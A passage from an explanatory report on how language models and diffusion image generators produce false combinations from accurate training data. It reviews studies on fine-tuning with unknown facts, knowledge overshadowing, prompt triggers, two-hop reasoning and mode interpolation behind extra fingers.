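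Further training on people the model had already seen did not cause this sudden loss. In one experiment with 128,000 people, 8,000 appeared eight times as often as the rest, and the model got only about half of the facts right for the other 120,000. Further training on those 120,000 raised its accuracy to nearly 70%. The damage came from adding new people, even though all the training data about them was accurate.

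Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found a related effect in PaLM 2-S, a Google language model. They used questions such as "Where is Paris located?", based on Wikidata, a public database. They first estimated what the model already knew by asking each question with ten different prompts and collecting 17 answers to each prompt, one at temperature 0 and 16 with some randomness. They classed a fact as "highly known" if all ten temperature-0 answers were right, "maybe known" if only some of them were, "weakly known" if only the random answers were ever right, and "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong.

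They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size that differed in the kinds of fact they contained, and tested the copies on other questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at two points, first when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked (after about five to ten passes through the data) and then after 50 passes, when the model had memorised the whole dataset.

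| Facts used for fine-tuning | All questions, best point | Highly known questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 98.7% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 98.4% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 95.0% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 95.6% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 98.0% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

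After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model wrongly answered 44% of the questions it had previously answered most reliably. The loss of accuracy was much smaller at the best point in training, because the model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones and had not yet memorised most of them. Removing the unknown facts from mixed datasets made almost no difference at that point, but improved accuracy considerably after 50 passes.

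Across all the mixtures, a simple formula described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K is the share of the dataset that consists of known facts the model had learned to answer during fine-tuning, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Accuracy is in percentage points. Learning an unknown fact therefore reduced accuracy on other questions by slightly more than learning a known one increased it.

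The harm also spread to seven types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where an unfamiliar place is could make the model worse at identifying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues think this happens because the model learns a general habit of giving answers its existing knowledge does not support.

To test a remedy, the researchers took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model and changed the answers for those facts to "I don't know". After 50 training passes, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, which works out to 34% of all the questions answered correctly and 21% wrongly. When trained on the original answers, it had answered every question, getting 39% right and 61% wrong. The change removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers but also lowered the share of correct answers by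 between four and five percentage points.

The experiment shows that learning true statements can make a model give more false answers, but those answers were not necessarily new combinations. Gekhman and colleagues did not control the text PaLM 2-S originally learned from, so a wrong answer could have been a falsehood in that text that the model had previously ranked below the correct answer. They also tested only one model and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly.

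A follow-up, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), uses synthetic biographies to separate the effects of different types of knowledge and task. It also describes a finding by Sun and colleagues (2025) that suggests where the wrong answers come from. After a model learned new facts, it assigned the answers from those facts a higher probability even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned that one company is based in Oslo might then place another company there too. This would be a recombination error, in which the model attaches a true answer to the wrong question.

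### Training on rewritten Wikipedia articles

The biographies and database entries in these experiments are much simpler than the text chatbots learn from. *It's All Training* (2026), by the AI company PleIAs and researchers at several European universities, describes a family of models that are closer to real chatbots but still learned from a limited set of text. They were trained only on SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens.

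Most of SYNTH is based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 of these come from Wikipedia volunteers' list of important topics, and the rest cover law, medicine and chemistry. The corpus also draws on 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, mostly recipes, and 130 other documents. It includes arithmetic problems and creative writing too.

The researchers trained the models on questions and answers generated from the articles, rather than on the articles themselves. One language model wrote questions about each passage. Another received each question, its passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection, then wrote out its reasoning and an answer. Both had been trained for these tasks on examples generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. The researchers repeated this about 100 times for each passage, varying the type and style of the questions. They designed 20% of the questions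 to require a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to always answer confidently.

To measure accuracy, the researchers chose 500 topics from the Wikipedia articles and asked each model, "What do you know about [topic]?" Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split every response into single claims, such as "Scipio Africanus was a Roman general", and classified each claim as supported by the Wikipedia text, contradicted by it, or neither. Precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of supported and contradicted claims.

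| Model | Training tokens | Supported | Contradicted | Inconclusive | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 56 million parameters | 180 billion | 16.3% | 21.7% | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| SYNTH, 600 million | 158 billion | 42.1% | 11.0% | 47.0% | 79.3% |
| SYNTH, 13 billion | 50 billion | 46.0% | 10.3% | 43.6% | 81.7% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion | 5.1 trillion | 33.1% | 7.0% | 59.9% | 82.6% |

The 13-billion-parameter model and OLMoE are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about a billion in both cases. OLMoE was trained on ordinary web text and serves as a comparison.

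The two larger SYNTH models contradicted the Wikipedia text in about one claim in ten, even though their training material came from the same articles. The true share of false claims could be much higher, depending on how many of the inconclusive claims were false. For the 600-million-parameter model, it could range from 11% if none were false to 58% if all were. Some inconclusive claims were not about the topic. About 6% of all extracted claims were about the speaker, such as apologies for not knowing something.

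Model size made a large difference, as it did for Hron and colleagues. The smallest model's claims contradicted the text more often than they agreed with it. But the larger mixture-of-experts model, trained only on rewritten Wikipedia, was no more precise than its web-trained counterpart, OLMoE. OLMoE scored slightly higher, by less than the margin of error, although *It's All Training*, which reports these scores, states that its own models have the highest precision in every size class. The SYNTH model has a higher share of supported claims, and it was trained on about a hundredth as much text.

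The models' written reasoning includes symbols for certainty and uncertainty. In the three larger models, including a 350-million-parameter one, answers tended to be less accurate when uncertainty symbols dominated the reasoning before them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the average supported share was 50% when certainty symbols dominated and 41% when uncertainty symbols did. In the smallest model, the symbols were unrelated to accuracy.

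### What the SYNTH models do outside their data

The researchers also asked about 600 topics from Wikipedia articles not used for SYNTH. They chose these topics to match the first 500 in popularity and in the share that were about people.

| Model | Topics | Declined to answer | Precision when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 13 billion | In the training articles | 19.8% | 81.8% |
| SYNTH, 13 billion | Not in them | 66.8% | 61.7% |
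| OLMoE, 7 billion | In the SYNTH articles | 0.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion | Not in them | 7.2% | 81.1% |

OLMoE's precision hardly changed, probably because its web data covered many of the topics in both groups. The SYNTH model usually declined to answer questions about unfamiliar topics, but when it did answer, more than a third of its checkable claims were false.

The SYNTH model's 199 attempts contained 960 supported claims and 596 contradicted ones. OLMoE's 557 attempts contained 10,581 supported claims and 2,459 contradicted ones. The SYNTH model produced about a quarter as many contradicted claims as OLMoE, but only about a tenth as many supported ones.

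Some of the "unseen" topics did appear in SYNTH, because Wikipedia articles mention many subjects in passing. An exact search found the titles of 298 of the 600 topics. For the other 302, the model declined to answer 74% of the time, and its precision when it answered fell to 55%. That is still far better than random guessing about birthdays would be, possibly because a title gives information about its subject. A model can guess that a topic with "Battle of" in its title is a battle, and a correct general claim counts as much as a correct date.

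The test has several weaknesses as evidence about accurate data. One is that a language model wrote the training text, so an answer in SYNTH could be wrong even if the Wikipedia passage was right. *Continually self-improving AI* used the same check on real and model-written documents, and found factual errors in 1.81% of the real documents, 15.09% of one model-written set and 8.65% of another. The generator of the second set had more real text to learn from. SYNTH uses a different method, in which the writing model is given the source passage, so these percentages don't estimate its error rate. But the writing model is also given a second, similar passage, which could lead it to attach a detail to the wrong subject. A model trained on that answer would then be repeating another model's recombination error.

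Training on the original articles would avoid this problem. The PleIAs researchers trained a 600-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, and then on chatbot conversations and multiple-choice questions so it could answer questions. On open-ended tests, it scored 10.2%, compared with 24.3% for the SYNTH model of the same size. These scores measure correct answers, so they don't show whether training on human-written articles led to fewer false claims.

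A language model also judged the claims, and its mistakes could change the results in either direction. The SYNTH models are small by current standards, and Hron and colleagues' results suggest that larger models would retain more of their training data.

The SYNTH experiment establishes only one of the four parts of the test, that the contradicted claims are false, and this depends on the judging model and Wikipedia being right. The researchers did not separate recombinations from other errors, so a wrong date taken from a neighbouring article and an invented battle would both count as contradictions. They also did not check whether the false claims already appeared in the training text. Others could search for those claims, since SYNTH is public and the researchers searched all 77.9 million entries for topic titles in the same way. However, an exact search would miss claims that the corpus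 expresses in different words.

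## Why does a language model join facts that do not belong together?

Hron and colleagues' models sometimes answered questions falsely even though the right answers appeared word for word in their training data. Random sampling explains many of those errors, but it does not explain why the models assigned the wrong answers so much probability. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which may operate together. In most of them, the model takes an association that is correct in one context and applies it in another where it is wrong.

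### Common facts displace rare ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data, to name some outstanding male nurses. Its list included a woman and someone from soccer. Female nurses appeared in the training data about 22 times as often as male nurses. When a question contains several conditions, a common association with one condition can make the model ignore another, an effect the researchers call knowledge overshadowing.

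Suppose the training data often pair A and B with the answer C, and only occasionally pair A and D with the answer E. If the model gives too little weight to B and D, it predicts the answer from A alone, which usually gives C. Given A and D, it then answers C, combining parts of two true statements into a false one. The one-word model of capitals made a similar error because its input did not include the city, whereas here the input includes D but D has too little effect on the answer.

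To measure this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on invented facts in which a common answer outnumbered a rare one by ratios from 10:1 to 100:1. Their follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives an example with six events. Five, such as a musician discovering a passion for jazz, take place in Dubai, and the sixth, a company's decision to move its headquarters, takes place in Istanbul. The model is trained on all six answers, and the error is to answer "Dubai" when asked about the company.

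The researchers calculated a relative hallucination rate by dividing the rate of this error by the rate of correct "Dubai" answers for the common events. If a model outputs "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and 45% of the Istanbul events, its relative hallucination rate is 50%.

According to Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper, this rate rises with the logarithm of the popularity ratio P, the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones:

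R(P) = α log(P/P₀),

where α and P₀ are constants. Every tenfold increase in P should therefore add the same number of percentage points. In the 2024 location test, Llama-2-7B's rate was 51.2% at a ratio of 10 to one and 74.4% at 100 to one, a difference of 23.2 points. The law then predicts a rate of 51.2 + 23.2 × log₁₀(25/10), or 60.4%, at 25 to one. The table makes the same calculation for another model, GPT-J-6B, using its own results at 10 and 100 to one.

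| Ratio | Llama-2-7B, measured | Llama-2-7B, predicted | GPT-J-6B, measured | GPT-J-6B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 51.2% | (used for fit) | 28.8% | (used for fit) |
| 25:1 | 59.4% | 60.4% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| 50:1 | 67.8% | 67.4% | 52.4% | 61.8% |
| 100:1 | 74.4% | (used for fit) | 76.0% | (used for fit) |

The law fits Llama-2-7B closely but overestimates GPT-J-6B's rate by 7 to 9 points in the middle of the range. It also can't hold at every ratio, because the line for Llama-2-7B would pass 100% at a ratio of about 1,270 to one.

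The 2025 paper proposes that the same logarithmic relationship holds for how long the shared text is compared with the words that distinguish the rare case. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", "singer" is one of seven tokens, which gives a relative length of 7. A model answered this prompt with Kim Jong Un, who is famous and North Korean but not a singer. The researchers also asked GPT-4o how likely a cat was to be alive if it was already dead when put in Schrödinger's box. GPT-4o correctly answered 0% to a short version of the question, but 50% to a longer version that described more of the box's contents. The second answer fit the usual thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive, despite the word "dead" in the prompt.

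In a third version of the law, larger models have higher rates. Hron and colleagues' larger models made fewer errors on facts they had seen, but the apparent difference reflects what was measured. Hron and colleagues counted errors across all their facts, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted them only on rare facts that compete with much more common near-copies. The evidence for a size effect is uneven. On random strings of tokens in the 2024 paper, the average rate was 77.3% for the smallest of five Pythia models and 82.1% for the largest, but it hardly changed among the three in between. Llama-2-7B reached 90.3%, but it differs from the Pythia models in more than size.

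Random strings are useful because a model can't have learned the associations between them from anywhere else. The 2025 paper fits its law to models trained on such strings. It describes these models as trained from scratch, although its appendix also gives the computing time for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the strings. The fitted law then predicted hallucination rates for models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English, with an average relative error of 8.0%, or four percentage points if the actual rate is 50%.

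Zhang and colleagues interpret overshadowing as generalisation taken too far. In one test, the hallucination rate rose when they increased weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's parameters small and usually helps it generalise. Rumelhart and McClelland's miniature network failed in a similar way when 17 regular patterns overrode its one exception.

### Fragments of a prompt trigger the wrong answer

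Overshadowing requires a common and a rare fact that share most of their wording. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general account, in which any subsequence of the prompt can trigger an answer. A subsequence is a group of tokens that stay in order but need not be next to each other.

In one example, a model has to complete the name of a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would be correct, but the model tends to produce "Elton John", who was not born in New York. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes that answer more likely, because Elton John composed songs for the film. The added sentence is not evidence that the singer is Elton John, but it contains words that often occur near his name.

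The researchers define the strength of an association as

Ψ = log [P(answer, given that the prompt contains the subsequence) / P(answer)].

If an answer follows 1% of all prompts but 20% of those containing a certain subsequence, Ψ is ln 20, or about 3.0. If the subsequences act independently, the logarithm of the answer's probability is its usual value plus the sum of their Ψ values. Suppose that Elvis Crespo and Elton John are equally likely in general, that "born in New York" adds 2.0 for Crespo, and that the words about the film add 3.0 for John. With no other associations, the model would be about 2.7 times (e¹) as likely to choose John, the wrong singer, as Crespo.

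To find which words triggered a hallucination, Sun and colleagues made 512 variants of the prompt by randomly replacing some tokens with similar ones. They looked for the subsequence most strongly associated with the false answer, starting with single tokens and adding one at a time. They then placed this subsequence in new text and checked whether the same false answer reappeared.

When the researchers kept half of each prompt's tokens, the false answer reappeared 46.5% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% of the time for OLMo-7B. The best older methods they tried for finding influential words reached 19.8% and 27.5%, respectively. Even when the researchers kept only a quarter of the tokens and replaced the rest at random, both models repeated the false answer more than 20% of the time.

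In one case, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a research paper from its web link and described a different, much more famous paper, the one that introduced the Adam training algorithm. Pieces of the web address and a few digits triggered the error. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when the researchers surrounded a similar link with random words in several languages, or with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

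Sun and colleagues also looked for the source of these associations in OLMo's training data, which contains about 400 million documents. For each trigger, they calculated what share of the documents containing it also contained the false answer. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the hallucination. The result supports the idea that models learn triggers from words that occur together. It doesn't show that the documents were accurate, since they are ordinary web text and some may contain the false claim.

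Sun and colleagues' theory also suggests why frequent associations tend to override rarer ones. In a simplified transformer, training corrects an association more strongly when its subsequence occurs more often and when the current prediction is more wrong. A rare subsequence therefore produces little correction even when the prediction is badly wrong. The researchers use the same framework to explain many other causes of hallucination, from outdated facts to random sampling, but they present those explanations as intuition, not proof.

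### Do newer models make these errors?

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families without web search. Each question gave a description that fitted two scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a physicist who did not formulate special relativity could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. If the strong link between relativity and Einstein outweighs the word "not", the model will answer Einstein.

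The researchers asked 2,925 such questions across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. When the models saw only the candidates' names, their error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, whereas random guessing would be wrong half the time. In many cases, the models answered correctly when asked separately about the facts they needed, so they had failed to use those facts in the comparison.

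A second test asked about everyday decisions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions of this kind, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Like the recombined facts, these errors of judgement come from letting a familiar association override a condition in the prompt.

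Hu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a model will produce a common association instead of a rarer correct one. One assumption is that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative probability of the two. This comes close to assuming the result, and the models that were right more than 97% of the time evidently did use the rest of the prompt. The experiments are better evidence, but they can't show how often each association occurred in the models' training data, which are not public.

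### The same inference can be right or wrong

A model needs associations to draw correct inferences, so removing them all would not be a solution. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same mechanism produces both correct inferences and hallucinations.

Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in Paris, that Alice speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. When asked what language Raul speaks, it answers "French", which is a sensible inference. If the second fact is instead that Alice codes in Java, the model answers "Java" when asked which programming language Raul uses. In both cases the model infers that Raul shares a second property with Alice because they live in the same city, but living in Paris has no bearing on a choice of programming language.

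To test this, the researchers fine-tuned five models on statements about people with invented names. Each group of people shared one of five pairs of properties, such as a city and a language. The training data gave the first property for everyone but the second for only 20%. The researchers then asked about the second property of the remaining 80% and recorded where the associated answer ranked among ten candidates, with 0 as the top rank. Ranking all ten at random would give an average of 4.5. A model that could identify the five answers of the right type, but not which of them belonged to the person, would average 2.

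| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

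The models nearly always ranked the real language first. They also learned most of the arbitrary associations, but less reliably, and Qwen-2-7B did not learn two of them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the real languages were easier because they matched what the models had already learned. A model could learn an association from as few as four people per group who had both properties.

The experiment shows that the models made unsupported inferences, but it doesn't show that those inferences were false. No training sentence gave Raul's programming language. If every Parisian whose programming language appears in the data uses Java, then Java is a reasonable guess for Raul, but it becomes a hallucination when the model presents it as a fact.

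Huang and colleagues explain the mechanism with a transformer small enough to analyse mathematically. A simplified version has just two people and a table of numbers that shows how strongly the model connects each person with each answer:

| | Paris | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The training data fix three of the numbers but allow many values of x, so the value the model learns depends on which solution the training method favours. In one version of the model, which stores this table directly, training favours the smallest sum of squares, 3 + x². This sum is smallest when x = 0, so this version learns nothing about Raul and Java.

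Transformers normally store such a table as the product of two smaller components. Training then favours a small nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be low when the table's rows repeat the same pattern. For this table, the square of the nuclear norm is 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|, which is lowest when x = 1, so the model gives Raul the same connection to Java as Alice. The calculation is the same if "French" replaces "Java", so the model cannot distinguish the sensible inference about French from the baseless one about Java.

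For the full problem, Huang and colleagues prove that the associated answer's score beats every other answer's by at least √(a/b) or 1, whichever is smaller. Here a is the number of people in a group for whom the data give both properties, and b is the number for whom they give only the first. On this scale, answers the model saw in training lead by at least 1. If the data give both properties for one person in five, the associated answer leads by at least 0.5, and for one person in a hundred, by at least about 0.1. The proof applies to a transformer with a single layer and a fixed attention pattern, so it is only a possible explanation of what happens in large models.

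### The signal that a name is familiar

A false association causes no harm if the model declines to answer. Anthropic's *Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes what may determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chatbots, answers or declines. The model refuses by default, and "known entity" features suppress the refusal, according to a summary in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that researchers can match to a concept, in this case a familiar name.

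When a question is about someone the model has learned a lot about, the features become active and suppress the refusal, so the model answers. If the name is familiar but the requested fact is not, the features may still suppress the refusal, and the model then fills in a plausible answer. Anthropic's researchers suggest that many hallucinations arise this way. That would fit DeepSeek-V3's three wrong guesses at Kalai's birthday, since his name appears on many papers, but Kalai and colleagues did not examine the model's internal activity.

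*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Ferrando and colleagues, had already reported similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. By artificially strengthening these features, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused. This shows that the features affect the model's behaviour, which a correlation alone would not show. The researchers found the features in the model before it was trained for conversation, and the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. Training the model to decline questions therefore seems to have used a signal that already existed.

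Ferrando and colleagues tested the effect only in English. The forum post describes a small follow-up in other languages. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet the author could steer this answer in the same way as answers based on correct facts. The signal seems to track whether the model recognises a name, not whether what it has learned about the name is true.

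This evidence covers one commercial model and one small open-weight model, so it is unclear how widely the mechanism applies or what share of hallucinations it causes. The mechanism explains why the model answers, but which wrong answer it gives must depend on something else, such as the associations that Sun and Huang and their colleagues describe.

### When a question needs two facts

A model can also state two facts correctly on their own but fail to combine them. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", it must first identify John Lennon and then retrieve the fact that he was married to Yoko Ono. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning. Success on such questions is hard to interpret, because the complete answer may have appeared in the training data.

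Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by using invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a town). They created 693 such pairs, put the two facts of each pair in separate training documents, and worded every question in 30 ways. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer, so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. They tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs.

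Researchers fine-tuned four models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four accurately answered questions about single facts. They also did well on questions that combined facts when they could write out the intermediate step, although GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When they had to answer the combined questions immediately, they did no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure gave the correct city about the same probability as a random city from another test question. Answering with that other city would be a clear recombination error, because it would attach a real city from the training data to the wrong person.

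The researchers considered whether the model failed because it stored the facts in the wrong order, but found evidence against this. A transformer processes its input through a series of layers, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If facts were spread randomly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, too many for storage order to explain an almost complete failure. Forcing Llama 3 to store the facts in the right order did not help, and neither did training it to represent the spouse internally before answering.

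Llama 3 did answer some questions correctly without writing out the steps when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs. It also answered some correctly when one fact was invented and the other was real, as in "Who created Kevin's favourite programming language?" In that experiment, it answered more than 99% of questions about the invented facts correctly, about 65% about the real ones and roughly 20% of the combined questions. If it had answered the combined question correctly whenever it could answer both separate questions, and success on one was independent of success on the other, it would have got about 64% right.

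Balesni and colleagues speculate that the internal pattern that makes a model write "Hay" differs from the pattern it needs to look up facts about Hay. Writing the name solves this because the model then reads it as new input. They were surprised that the model could combine an invented fact with a real one, and left the reason to future research.

A model can fail to combine two facts correctly even when both are in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, report that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting premises. They trained a three-layer transformer on artificial examples of the task. It guessed at random for a long time, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy once it had learned to ignore the distractions.

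Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Balesni and colleagues' models could combine separately learned facts when they wrote out such steps, so reasoning models should make fewer errors of this kind. This is an inference, because none of the four models they tested was a reasoning model. A model that writes out its steps can still recall a wrong fact at one of them or overlook a condition. Even the best configuration in Hu and colleagues' 2026 test chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% of cases.

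The experiments on these mechanisms differ in how much the researchers knew about the training data:

| Evidence | What the researchers controlled | What they did not control |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, random strings | All the data, if the models started from scratch | – |
| Huang and colleagues, one-layer model | All the data | – |
| Guo and colleagues, three-layer model | All the data | – |
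| Invented facts in the Zhang, Huang and Balesni experiments | The added facts | The models' original training text |
| Sun and colleagues, OLMo-7B | Nothing, but they could search the data | Whether the text was true |
| Hu and colleagues; Claude 3.5 Haiku; Gemma 2 2B | Only the prompts or the models' internal activity | All the training data |

The cleanest evidence therefore comes from artificial tasks, which show that true or consistent data are enough to produce false associations. Tests on commercial models show that similar errors occur in practice, but not that accurate data caused them.

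### Do errors multiply over many steps?

If a model needs 20 steps to reach an answer and gets each one right 98% of the time, a simple calculation gives the probability that all 20 are right as

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

A small error rate per step would then spoil a third of the answers. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them, and other assumptions give very different results:

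| Assumption, with 98% average accuracy per step | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|
| No answer contains more than one error | 60% |
| Errors are independent | 67% |
| Errors are independent, and the model corrects half of them | 82% |
| Errors are independent, and the model corrects nine in ten | 96% |
| All errors fall in the same 2% of answers | 98% |

Errors are unlikely to be independent. A model will probably make several mistakes in an answer about a topic it has learned little about, and few in answers about familiar topics. This clustering raises the share of answers with no errors. But an average accuracy of 98% per step can hide one difficult step. If 19 steps are always right and the other is right only 60% of the time, the average is 98% but only 60% of answers are free of errors.

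The 67% figure would be exact if 98% were the accuracy of each step when all the previous steps are right. What happens after the first error then doesn't change the share of flawless answers, but it affects how many falsehoods the flawed ones contain. Sun and colleagues point out that a false statement already in the text can strengthen the association with further false answers, as the sentence about *The Lion King* did for Elton John. A model that checks its work may instead detect the mistake and go back. It can also reach the right conclusion despite a wrong step if the conclusion doesn't depend on that step.

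## How do image generators produce combinations absent from their training images?

Image generators also work in many steps, revising the whole picture at each one. Many are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added to real images. During training, a program adds random noise to an image in small steps, often 1,000, until only noise is left. A neural network learns to predict the noise in each noisy version. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise the network predicts, and repeats this until a clean image remains.

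Predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the score function. If p(x) is the probability density of noisy images, the score is the gradient of log p(x). It gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels would raise the image's probability fastest. When the noise has standard deviation τ, and the program only adds noise without rescaling the image,

score = (x̂ − x) / τ².

Here x is the noisy image, and x̂ is the average of all the clean images it could have come from, each weighted by its probability. The score therefore points from the noisy image towards the best guess of the clean one.

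Suppose each image has a single pixel, whose value is 1 in half the images and 2 in the other half. The best guess then depends on the noisy value and the amount of noise:

| Noisy value | Best guess, τ = 1 | Best guess, τ = 0.1 | Best guess, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 1.60 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

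As the noisy value increases, the best guess rises from 1 to 2. The rise is gradual when there is a lot of noise, but when there is little, almost all of it happens close to 1.5. For τ = 0.05, the score changes from about −192 at 1.48 to about +192 at 1.52.

### A jump that a smooth network cannot copy

Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so they replace this jump with a gentler slope. Near 1.5, the learned score pushes values too weakly towards either side, so some are still in the gap after the last step. Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation, because the separate clusters in a distribution are called its modes.

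They first tested it on single numbers from three narrow bell-shaped clusters, centred on 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 of these numbers and had it generate 100 million more. Some landed in the gaps between clusters, where the real distribution has almost no probability and the training data had no examples. Such errors became rarer with more training data or more sampling steps. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer numbers landed in the wider gap between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2.

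In a second test, with 25 clusters in a square grid, the in-between points appeared only between nearest neighbours. When the researchers rotated the grid into a diamond, no points appeared between horizontally adjacent clusters, since these were no longer nearest neighbours.

Aithal and colleagues calculated the true score for these artificial clusters from a formula and used it in place of the network's estimate, generating samples with the same step-by-step procedure. No interpolation occurred. This control is the best evidence for their explanation, because it shows that the errors came from the network's approximation and not from the procedure. Consistent with this, the learned score was much smoother than the true one between clusters, especially in the last 20 steps.

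A value between two clusters is not always an error. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that people can guide a diffusion model to blend attributes in ways absent from its training data. A model trained only on faces with broad smiles or no smile can produce faint smiles, which real people also have.

### Repeated shapes and extra fingers

In Aithal and colleagues' dataset of triangles, squares and pentagons, no training image contained the same shape twice. After training on 5,000 such images, the model repeated a shape in about 5% of the images it generated.

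Aithal and colleagues argue that these errors come from interpolation in the network's internal representation. The errors cannot be averages of pixels, because averaging a picture of a square near the top with one of a square near the bottom would give two faint squares, and the generated squares were solid. When the researchers plotted the activity of the network's middle layer, images with a square at the top formed one group, images with a square at the bottom formed another, and images with both lay between them. The plot used t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances, so this evidence is weaker than the control with the true score.

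The hand photographs came from 190 people, who opened and closed their fingers in front of a plain white background. A model trained on these pictures still drew hands with missing fingers and hands with six to eight. Its errors can't be explained by small or partly hidden hands in the training photographs, which people often blame for bad hands. Of the 128 generated images for which the researchers give labels, 88 showed five fingers and 40 (31%) showed some other number. The researchers do not say whether they chose these images at random, so 31% may not be the model's overall error rate.

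An extra finger resembles a repeated square, because each finger looks normal and only the number is wrong. The researchers could not repeat their control on photographs of hands, because nobody has a formula for the true score of those images, and they describe mode interpolation in hands as a hypothesis.

They also built a detector for bad samples. At every step, subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the finished image. This estimate soon settles down for a good sample but tends to keep changing for a bad one. The detector measures the variance of the estimate over a chosen range of steps and rejects samples with a high variance.

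| Test | Bad samples removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Clusters in a grid | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

Out of 1,000 generated shape images, about 50 would be bad. The detector would remove all but two or three of these, along with about 48 good images, reducing the error rate from 5% to about 0.3%. If 31% of the hands were wrong, the error rate would fall to about 10%. Aithal and colleagues say the detector depends on choosing the right range of steps, and the best range differed between datasets.

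Without a filter, the errors can accumulate. When the researchers trained successive models, each on images generated by the one before, the share of images with repeated shapes grew rapidly.

### Why a continuous generator must fill the gap

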